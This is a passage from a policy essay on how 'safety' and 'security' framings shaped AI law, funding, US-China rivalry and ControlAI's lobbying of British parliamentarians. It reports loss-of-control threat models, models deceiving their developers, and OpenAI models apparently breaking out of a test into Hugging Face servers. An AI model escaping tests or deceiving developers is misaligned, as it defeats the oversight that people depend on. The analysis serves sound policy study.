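The word "security" did not bring money or staff either. Edaily (2026), a South Korean business newspaper, counted six technical evaluators at the country's institute, compared with 200 people in Britain and 34 in the United States. This probably overstates Britain's lead, because a table by Japan's Cabinet Office lists only about 90 experts among the British institute's staff of more than 200. The same table gives Japan 31 people, some of them on loan from other organisations. Asia News Network reported in *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* that the government planned to double the number. Britain already had a large lead before it changed its institute's name, thanks to an initial budget of £100 million, so the figures don't show that "security" attracts more funding than "safety".

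Kim described other limits in an interview with ZDNet Korea (2026). His institute cannot approve or stop a release, and it cannot count on companies to invite it to test their models. He hoped to gain access through diplomacy and legislation. His plans nevertheless show how broad the work of a "safety" institute can still be, and Britain's institute had given up much of that range. He wanted specialists to evaluate models that help people make dangerous chemicals and also models that make teenagers addicted, and he was preparing a website where the public could report harm.

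Both vocabularies can also appear in a single agreement. In October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed what they had called the Science of AI Safety Partnership in 2024. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes cooperation between the "Canadian AI Safety Institute" and the "UK AI Security Institute". Along with the new title, the governments added an agreement to send sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance they share with the United States, Australia and New Zealand.

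### Whether milder titles brought milder duties

California offers the clearest comparison because one state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two AI bills with different wording in their titles. The first, SB 1047, had "Safe and Secure Innovation" in its title, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The second, SB 53, was called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

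The duties became much milder. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon. It would also have required a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. SB 53 contains none of these requirements. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation that caused harm could have cost a developer 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or about $10 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

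SB 53's milder duties came largely from expert advice, not from its milder title. After his veto, Newsom consulted a group of experts, who recommended disclosure and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 largely around their recommendations, so "transparency" described the bill accurately. The new word did not narrow the risks covered, which include models that help people make weapons and models that evade their developers' control. SB 53 is also more explicit about deception than most official texts with "safety" in the title. A company must report a model that deceives it outside a test if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

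New York kept the word "safety" in the title of its AI law but weakened the law's requirements. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, which meant dropping the ban. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Developers must still report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's.

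The European Union used both words in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code's chapter for the most capable models is called "Safety and Security". Signing the code is voluntary for companies, but the duties it spells out come from the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

| Text | Key word in the title | Does it bar the release of a model that is too dangerous? | Does it require outside checks? | Does it cover loss of control? |
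|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safe and secure | Yes | Yes, a yearly audit | Yes |
| SB 53 | Transparency | No | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Safety | No | No | Yes |
| EU code, frontier chapter | Safety and security | Yes, if the signatory judges the risk unacceptable | Yes, with exceptions | Yes |

The two American laws in force or about to take effect use different key words but impose similar duties, and in both cases the governor wanted lighter rules. A law's title is therefore not a reliable sign of how strict it is, although in California a supporter of tougher rules could have correctly taken the change in wording as a sign of weaker ones.

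### Funders choose softer words

Some private funders of safety research also changed their language. Open Philanthropy, the largest of them, became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, saying that it now worked with many donors besides its founders, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The old name had not included "safety", so the change is only weak evidence that it was avoiding the word. It had also changed the name of its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI", which is more telling. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation created by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, renamed its "AI Safety Science" research programme "Science of Trustworthy AI".

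Political caution is a plausible motive for both programme names, but not the only one. "Navigating" allows for grants that have little to do with accidents, and "trustworthy" may attract computer scientists who do not see themselves as part of the safety movement. Both funders continued to pay for research on understanding and controlling advanced models. Other organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, kept "safety" in their names.

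### The report that kept its name

The strongest counterexample is the International AI Safety Report, the scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The interim version of May 2024 was titled the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The first full edition, in January 2025, took the shorter name, which uses "safety" more plainly. The second edition kept that name in February 2026, a year after Britain had renamed its institute.

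Although the British institute had removed "safety" from its own name, it supports the International AI Safety Report and promotes it abroad. In May 2026 it helped to organise a discussion of the new edition in Seoul, which the British embassy hosted, according to KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held*. Korea AISI (2026) had already published a Korean version of the first edition, in which its experts took particular care to use terms consistently.

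Both editions have a section on loss of control, which the writers class as a possible malfunction of AI systems, separate from malicious use. The first edition also had a section on bias. The second kept the report's name but dropped that section, because the writers had narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. Discrimination had lost its place at the two institutes in much the same way. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

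By the autumn of 2026, "safety" was returning to the titles of international agreements. In September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing a new AI safety organisation with other governments. On 9 November, Canada announced that it had joined France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". Ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, also signed. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed.

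## Does the language of national security bring protection or a race?

The argument over AI and national security is mostly about the United States and China, and neither government has signed the Paris call. From 2024 on, people who wanted to prevent AI disasters disagreed about whether to present the danger as a matter of national interest. Some thought governments would act in time only if they saw a threat to the nation. Others expected that officials who saw such a threat would look for a rival to beat, and then build dangerous systems faster, in secret and for military use.

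Much of the dispute concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### The case for treating AI as a security threat

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), published a month after Britain renamed its institute, made the fullest case for the language of national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares data for training models. They argued that the best way to deal with AI's challenges was to look at them "through a national security lens".

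Their case is easiest to follow for terrorism and cyberattacks. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had little expertise, released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A similar group guided by an AI system might make a pathogen that spreads by itself. A hacker might switch thousands of digital thermostats on and off until the power surges burned out transformers that take years to replace. Attackers have the advantage in both cases, because cures are slow to develop and power and water plants often run outdated software. These dangers have human culprits, so security officials already know how to think about them.

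Security agencies can trace smuggled chips across borders and find out what a foreign government is building in secret. An AI company can train its model to refuse a request for a poison recipe, but it can do neither of those things. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, with a licence for each sale and inspectors to check that the chips are where the buyer said they would be. Governments also fund security on a far larger scale than safety researchers are used to. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, cost 0.4 percent of the country's GDP.

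The political argument is that security crosses party lines, as the tests for weapons and cyber risks under both Biden and Trump suggest.

Loss of control fits the language of security less easily, but Hendrycks and colleagues listed uncontrolled AI as a threat to national security alongside rival states and terrorists. They worried most about AI systems that do AI research without human help. A developer could run 10,000 copies of a system that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They thought that people who started such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. They also used "AI security" for safeguards that keep models controllable, a much wider meaning than the British government had given the term in 2023.

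### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* is best known for its theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name copies mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

In the theory, a government that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear for its own survival, whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. It would try to stop the project and would have a good chance of succeeding, because data centres are easy to damage. Since every government can work this out, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance, and none has much reason to begin one. The result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence without a long treaty negotiation.

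The sabotage could start quietly, with spies reading the developers' messages and hackers or bribed insiders corrupting the training so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. If that failed, a state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centres' cooling or power supply. The next steps would be missile strikes on data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors did not think a government could avoid sabotage by building data centres underground, which would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and would not keep out hackers or insiders.

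They accepted that such a standoff could go wrong. To make it safer, they wanted governments to agree in advance on what each level of attack means and to build large data centres far from cities. Governments would also have to allow inspections, so that nobody attacked a site that only ran consumer services.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical case for cooperation, treats deterrence as promising but raises several objections. Sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than stop it for good, and it could lead to military escalation. More seriously, developers might learn to protect their projects from hackers, which would leave governments with only missiles to threaten each other with. Deterrence based on missile strikes is much more dangerous than deterrence based on computer viruses.

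*Superintelligence Strategy* opposed racing to superintelligence through an American Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that China would not wait passively for the United States to dominate it. It warned that officials in a race might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control, reasoning as people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". For comparison, it cited the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept no more than a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. People can therefore use the language of national security without supporting a race, although politicians can adopt the language and omit the warning.

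### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across most tasks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) replied to this kind of proposal the following month in *The Manhattan Trap*. They started from the premises of people who wanted to race to superintelligence, assuming that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments were rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival. They argued that anyone who accepts these premises should not want a race.

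The first danger they drew from those premises is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. Foreign spies who got into the project could steal the model and remove the American lead, but keeping them out would give their governments more reason to use force. A rival might refrain from attacking if it thought it could win the race itself, but then the race would be so close that nobody could pause for safety work without falling behind.

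Another risk is loss of control. A system gives a decisive advantage only if it improves too fast for others to catch up, but the faster it improves, the less time there is to develop ways to control it. A system that could defeat every army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely loss of control is, claiming only that the premises behind a race make it more likely and more harmful.

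Winning the race could destroy the democracy that the winner wanted to defend. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. A project that has to be fast and secret also leaves little room for democratic control, even though people who want the United States to win usually say that they want to protect democracy from authoritarian government.

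Katzke and Futerman agreed with Hendrycks and his co-authors that governments would attack a rival's project, but they saw a cause of war where Hendrycks's group saw a source of stability. The two groups disagreed about whether an attack could remain limited. Corrupting a training run might cause no more than a diplomatic quarrel, but a missile strike on American soil would almost certainly cause something worse.

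Some analysts reject the premises of *The Manhattan Trap*. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes the idea that one winner will take everything. It puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two or three months, down from an estimated 12 to 14, and notes that the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025. If leads are that short, a decisive advantage looks unlikely, which would weaken the argument that a race leads to war but also remove the main reason for racing.

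### A race between two states, in numbers

A simple example shows how much depends on loss of control. Suppose states A and B each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. The scores below are invented, and higher is better for A. If nobody can lose control of the superintelligence, A gets 10 for winning alone, 6 if both hold back, 3 if both race and 0 if B wins alone.

Suppose that any race carries a 30 percent chance of a loss of control that harms both states equally. A might value that disaster at 0, no worse than defeat by B, or at −10, much worse than defeat. At −10, racing alone is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4 to A.

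| What the states do | No loss of control | 30% risk, disaster counts as 0 | 30% risk, disaster counts as −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A races, B holds back | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| A holds back, B races | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Both race | 3 | 2.1 | −0.9 |

If there is no risk of losing control, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B holds back, racing gives A 10 instead of 6, and if B races, it gives A 3 instead of 0. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 3, when each would have got 6 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

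A should still race if it considers the disaster no worse than defeat, since 7 is more than 6 and 2.1 is more than 0. But if A counts the disaster as −10, its best choice depends on B. A should hold back if B does, because 6 is better than 4, and race if B races, because −0.9 is better than −3. Katzke and Futerman call a situation like this a trust dilemma, in which both states want to hold back and each will do so if it is confident enough that the other will.

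How confident A has to be depends on how bad the disaster would be. With the disaster at −10, A should hold back only if it thinks B is at least 51 percent likely to do the same. At −100, 7 percent is enough. Katzke and Futerman instead give each state 10 if both cooperate, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This is why they think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

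Beliefs about the risk matter just as much. A leader who counts the disaster as −10 but puts its chance at 5 percent will race, because racing alone is then worth 9. The trust dilemma exists only if both countries' leaders take loss of control seriously and each knows the other does.

The example assumes the same risk whether one state races or both do, but competition would probably make both less careful, which is a reason to hold back.

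### Protecting the nation or protecting humanity

Scholars of securitisation ask what a speaker wants to protect, and whether a state races can depend on the answer. A leader who cares only about the nation's survival treats conquest and extinction as equally bad, and in the example races at a 30 percent risk. A leader who also cares whether humanity survives may hold back.

The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote in 2023 about "macrosecuritization failure", states' failure to treat dangers to all of humanity as security threats, and connected it with great power rivalry. In a passage that Katzke and Futerman quote, he points out that anything that ends humanity also ends every nation. States that put survival first should therefore remove such dangers, and he saw their failure to do so as a problem for theories that assume survival is every state's first priority.

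Katzke and Futerman accepted his logic but not his conclusion. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't, and they regard the two outcomes as equally disastrous. They would rationally build it, even though losing control would endanger everyone. But the 20 percent is not fixed, and a reliable agreement that reduced it to 5 percent would make holding back the better choice.

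When the AI Now Institute's Khlaaf criticised the British institute's work with the defence laboratory, she added that nobody could easily fix the weaknesses of frontier models. On her account, a government that adopted AI to improve its security could become less secure, even without superintelligence or a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* contains a similar tension. The paper says it is increasingly essential for armed forces to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully bring AI into command. It also describes how people could gradually lose control as each army hands over more decisions to AI, because an army that refused would lose. Care is supposed to keep the recommendation from leading to that loss of control, but careful armies are most at risk of falling behind in a competition.

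### Could rivals check on each other?

People who oppose a race still have to explain why either government would trust the other. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on arms control research, which finds that inspections often fail because they reveal either too little to prove compliance or so much that they expose military secrets. Agreements work best when a technology is easy to tell apart from civilian ones and a country's economy does not yet depend on it.

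By that standard, a treaty on all military AI would probably fail, since the same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army. Katzke and Futerman thought a treaty on superintelligence alone was more likely to succeed, because such a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and features built into chips could supply more evidence. They admitted verification would become harder if developers learned to train such systems with far less computing power or across many scattered sites.

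The political obstacles may be greater than the technical ones. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, judges enforceable agreements "politically untenable" for both countries at present. It argues that the United States prefers to protect its AI industry from regulation, while China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential model files and training processes. The objection about access applies to inspecting models, but much less to counting data centres by satellite. To address it for inspections, Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested that an AI system could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the project complied.

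*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) argues that a crisis could lead to global coordination. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors had dismissed a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of working in secret. Verification would address the suspicion but not the military demand.

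By late 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI, though they had agreed on nothing that inspectors could verify. After a September summit in Washington, they announced a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a regular dialogue would begin by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

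The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he insisted that competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement. The agreement addresses the fear that a machine might start a war, but does not limit how powerful a system either country may build.

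### What a Communist Party journal wrote about loss of control

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). In it, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The essay is evidence against the assumption, common among supporters of a race, that China's leaders do not share Western fears about losing control of AI and so would not slow down.

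AI safety researchers had been describing this danger for years in much the same terms. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs (2026) quoted his judgement in *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post, but cautioned that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Eleven days later, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the warning in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), so the editors evidently did not regard it as a slip.

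The concern was not new either. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A commentary by Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026) on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for a possible loss of control of AI?"), described loss of control as a risk that more and more people consider real. It also quoted a sceptic, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds that people project their own behaviour onto machines. But it used the incident to criticise the United States for leaving AI to the market and paying too little attention to safety.

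Qing Yuan combined concern with rivalry in a similar way. The essay accuses "certain countries" of *fàn ānquánhuà*, stretching the idea of security to cover too much, and of doing so to justify repeated export controls. This is close to the academic critique of securitisation, but it appears in a party journal and is directed at a competitor. According to the essay, this has destroyed trust and blocked cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. That may be partly true, but the complaint also serves China's interest in buying advanced chips.

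Qing Yuan's remedies are cautious. The essay calls for early-warning and emergency systems that keep AI under human control, but not for slower development. To build trust, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. None of these would show either government whether the other was building superintelligence. Chinese developers do not appear to be holding back. jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI company, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which sounds like a step towards the process the essay warns about.

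Xi Jinping had also called for AI to stay under human control, in a speech in Shanghai in July. Some outsiders doubt that China's calls for control are mainly about safety. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) described China's approach as "similarly competitive", because its new World AI Cooperation Organization was meant to counterbalance American influence over global norms. Still, a government can fear losing control of AI and also want its rival to bear most of the burden of preventing it. The essay is good evidence that people with official standing in China take the danger seriously enough to put it in writing, but much weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its own developers.

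### Did the words change policy?

The critics' strongest claim is that describing AI in terms of national security helps cause the race it seems only to describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. It cites a chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the AI race "the most dangerous fiction" in the chapter's title.

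The language of national security could encourage a race fairly directly, because governments judge a rival's intentions partly from what influential people in that country say. In October 2024 Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's victory in the Cold War. Katzke and Futerman argued that such statements give China and Russia good reason to fear an American project. This is plausible, but they inferred it from how a rational state would react and did not show that Amodei's essay led to any Chinese decision.

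The order of events fits the claim only loosely. At the end of 2024, Katzke and Futerman observed that the idea of racing to superintelligence was gaining influence but had not yet changed American military and industrial policy much. Seven months later, the White House wrote of a "race to achieve global dominance". But in between, Trump returned to office and DeepSeek released its new model, and either event could explain the change without any help from safety advocates. The White House plan also did not set up the Manhattan Project for superintelligence that the commission had wanted.

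The rivalry between the United States and China also predates the shift from "safety" to "security". The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a year before the first AI safety institute was founded. The restrictions continued under both Joe Biden, who spoke of AI safety, and Donald Trump, who disliked the word "safety".

November 2026 was a better test, because for a few days the language became more cooperative while the rivalry remained. After meeting Xi, Trump said they would agree on "joint guardrails". Yet he also rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent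 defended both the agreement on military decisions and the need to keep America's technological lead in the same interview. The United States tightened its chip policy despite the friendlier language, and the agreement still went ahead.

One week is a small sample, and presidents may need years to act on what they say. Stronger evidence would be internal papers in which officials rejected a measure, then accepted it once someone presented it as a way to beat China. Without such evidence, existing rivalry is the better explanation for the competition over chips and models. Language is more likely to have influenced how leaders weigh losing control of AI against losing to a rival, and in the two-state example that comparison alone was enough to change the choice.

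## Security language or plain talk of extinction

Leaders can weigh losing control of AI against losing to a rival only if someone has told them that the first could happen. People who fear a loss of control disagree about how to warn them. Some prefer to start with hackers, bioweapons and unreliable systems, which officials already consider their responsibility. Others think advocates should say outright that AI might kill everyone. This second group includes the campaign group ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early centre of research on superintelligence.

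### Speaking the officials' language

Three days after Britain renamed its institute, Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that the advocates' 2023 methods were obsolete. Most politicians then had no opinion on AI, so an advocate could offer a conservative an argument about national security and get a fresh hearing. By 2025, Leicht wrote, policymakers already knew the main arguments, and advising them had become much more like ordinary lobbying, which needs allies and political capital. A better word may therefore not be enough, because a politician who has already taken sides may recognise the old cause under its new name.

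Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends pursuing whatever governments will accept now while drafting stronger measures for when an incident makes them politically possible. Security language is useful in such a plan because a government that tests whether models can help people make bioweapons acquires staff, methods and contacts in the companies, which it could later use to test models for deception.

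The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* said American policymakers could copy the British name if they liked. But it warned that focusing on misuse alone was like ignoring the safety of an aeroplane "and only worrying about who the pilot is".

Writers on safety researchers' forums have also debated whether to give up the term "AI safety". *Alignment and safety part one*, a LessWrong post, complains that the Trump administration and technology interests had confused the term with "wokeness" so that they could dismiss fears of unemployment and extinction. The post says this led to some rebranding as "AI security", but does not find the discussion "too poisoned" overall. A comment under *Branding*, an older kind of debate about what to call the field, compares AI with firearms. The commenter says some leaders take "safety" to mean teaching people to handle a gun properly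 while others take it to mean banning guns, and suggests saying "control" to the second group. But people who want to prohibit superintelligence are asking for a ban, and calling it "control" will not hide that for long.

Leicht's essay *AI Safety Policy Won't Go On Like This* drew a similar exchange. It welcomed a change of language, arguing that "strategies on how not to be killed" make a terrible political slogan. A commenter replied that not being killed was still what they cared about, and recalled an earlier attempt to rename the field "AINotKillEveryoneism".

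### Saying it plainly

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, wants people to say what they believe about AI dangers "loudly and often", especially if they work in policy. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that listeners treat the worry as shameful if an advocate seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to see an obvious and serious threat if the advocate does. Advocates can also easily mistake their own discomfort at saying something strange for evidence that officials would reject it.

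In 2025 Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published a book whose title states the danger bluntly, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page on its website, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, includes praise from a former director on the White House National Security Council and a former under secretary of homeland security. Advocates supposedly need gentler words for people like these. But publishers ask for praise from readers they expect to be sympathetic, so the endorsements show only that some former security officials will publicly praise a book that makes this claim.

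An example illustrates the case against softened language. Suppose an adviser believes that superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, but talks to a minister only about bioweapons. The minister pays for better tests and for filters that block dangerous biology questions, which is sensible given what he has heard. Two years later, a company announces that its AI will design its own successor. The filters work, so the minister sees no reason to object. The adviser now has to make a far more alarming argument and explain why she never mentioned it before.

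In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who briefs British politicians for ControlAI, gives a more practical reason for candour. She warns that politicians talk to each other, so an advocate who changes the message to please one party will lose the trust of everyone who notices. Her rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat."

### When does tact become deception?

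The adviser told the minister nothing false. Advocates always choose what to emphasize, and an official responsible for hospital computers needs to hear about cyberattacks first. Many people in the field also think extinction is unlikely and worry about cyberattacks and weapons for their own sake, so they are being candid when they use the language of security.

Using security language stops being candid when an advocate privately considers the stated danger minor and expects an official to draw the wrong conclusion about what is at stake. One test is whether the official would feel misled after reading what the advocate writes for colleagues. The official could easily come across it, since much of the argument about wording takes place on public forums, where opponents can read it too.

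Plain talk can mislead as well. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, says that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and that no method exists to control it. A reader could easily conclude that experts agree extinction is coming, but the 2023 extinction statement called it a risk and gave no probability. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5 percent should say so, even if "everyone dies" is more memorable.

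An advocate can also raise the subject gradually without concealing the worst case. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* advises against "jumping headfirst" into existential risk with a newcomer, but it suggests "human extinction" as an everyday replacement for the jargon.

### ControlAI's campaign in the British parliaments

ControlAI has tested plain talk of extinction on politicians more thoroughly than anyone else. It began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, when it had no contacts among them, and asked each to sign a short statement. Several MPs and staffers warned beforehand that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

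The pitch relied heavily on authority. García Martínez explains in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that if she announced an extinction risk, she would have to prove it herself. So she showed politicians the 2023 statement and the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed it. If they suspected the executives of hype, she pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

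About one in three of the first 70 or so politicians signed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post by lgonza on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the campaign had 125 supporters by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between MPs and peers, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5 percent of the politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. Roughly three full-time staff did this work.

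If both rates count the same thing, well over half of the later meetings must have succeeded. The statement's wording had not changed, so it cannot explain the higher success rate. García Martínez thinks the campaign began to spread by itself once it had 40 or 50 supporters, because politicians trusted colleagues who had signed. She also credits emails from constituents and the growing visibility of harms such as sexualised deepfakes.

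The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including these three.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | What politicians backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from 2024 | 125, about 46 of them MPs | 16 months | Binding rules for the most powerful AI |
| Zero Hour, from 2020 | 246, of them 192 MPs | About 5½ years | A climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge, from 2011 | 87 MPs | About 12 months | A referendum on EU membership |
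| The Big Ask, from 2005 | 412 MPs | 3½ years | A motion for a climate law, which Parliament passed in 2008 |

ControlAI recruited nearly eight supporters a month and Zero Hour fewer than four. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI, but the Pledge had a sympathetic press and a familiar cause, whereas most of the politicians ControlAI met knew little about AI. The post is by two members of a group that collaborates with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. They also count from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Counting from September would reduce ControlAI's rate to about six a month.

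The statement is also milder than ControlAI's aims, and a politician could sign it without wanting to prohibit anything. Its first sentence reports that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so signatories need not make the claim themselves. It then praises specialised AI and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

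Support for an actual ban came later and was smaller. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to outlaw the development of superintelligence in Britain. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. The government refused. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

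The campaign has done more to get the subject discussed than to change policy. In two House of Lords debates in January 2026, Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt each thanked ControlAI for its help (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026; Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt asked about an international moratorium. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, promised to keep the Lords informed but would not "speculate on any further legislation" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead a debate on 19 November that Davies described as the first in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI (*Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026).

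One reason for the limited effect may be that ControlAI mostly met politicians who were not ministers. According to lgonza, official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, while ControlAI had about one.

### Plain speakers who also talk about security

ControlAI's campaign combines plain talk with security language. Its *2025 Impact report* promises to inform lawmakers "without mincing words", but describes its British supporters as people who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Sobel's bill has "Security" in its title. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and said that Britain had to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union.

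ControlAI therefore uses the vocabulary of security but still mentions extinction. This avoids the problem the adviser had with the minister, because a politician who signs has at least read the word "extinction". But it also brings in allies with other aims. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who campaigns with the group, says in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) that success would mean official recognition of that threat and "serious and significant investment" in British AI. That investment might reduce Britain's dependence on foreign models, but it could also add another competitor to the race that ControlAI wants to stop.

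### The October 2025 call for a prohibition

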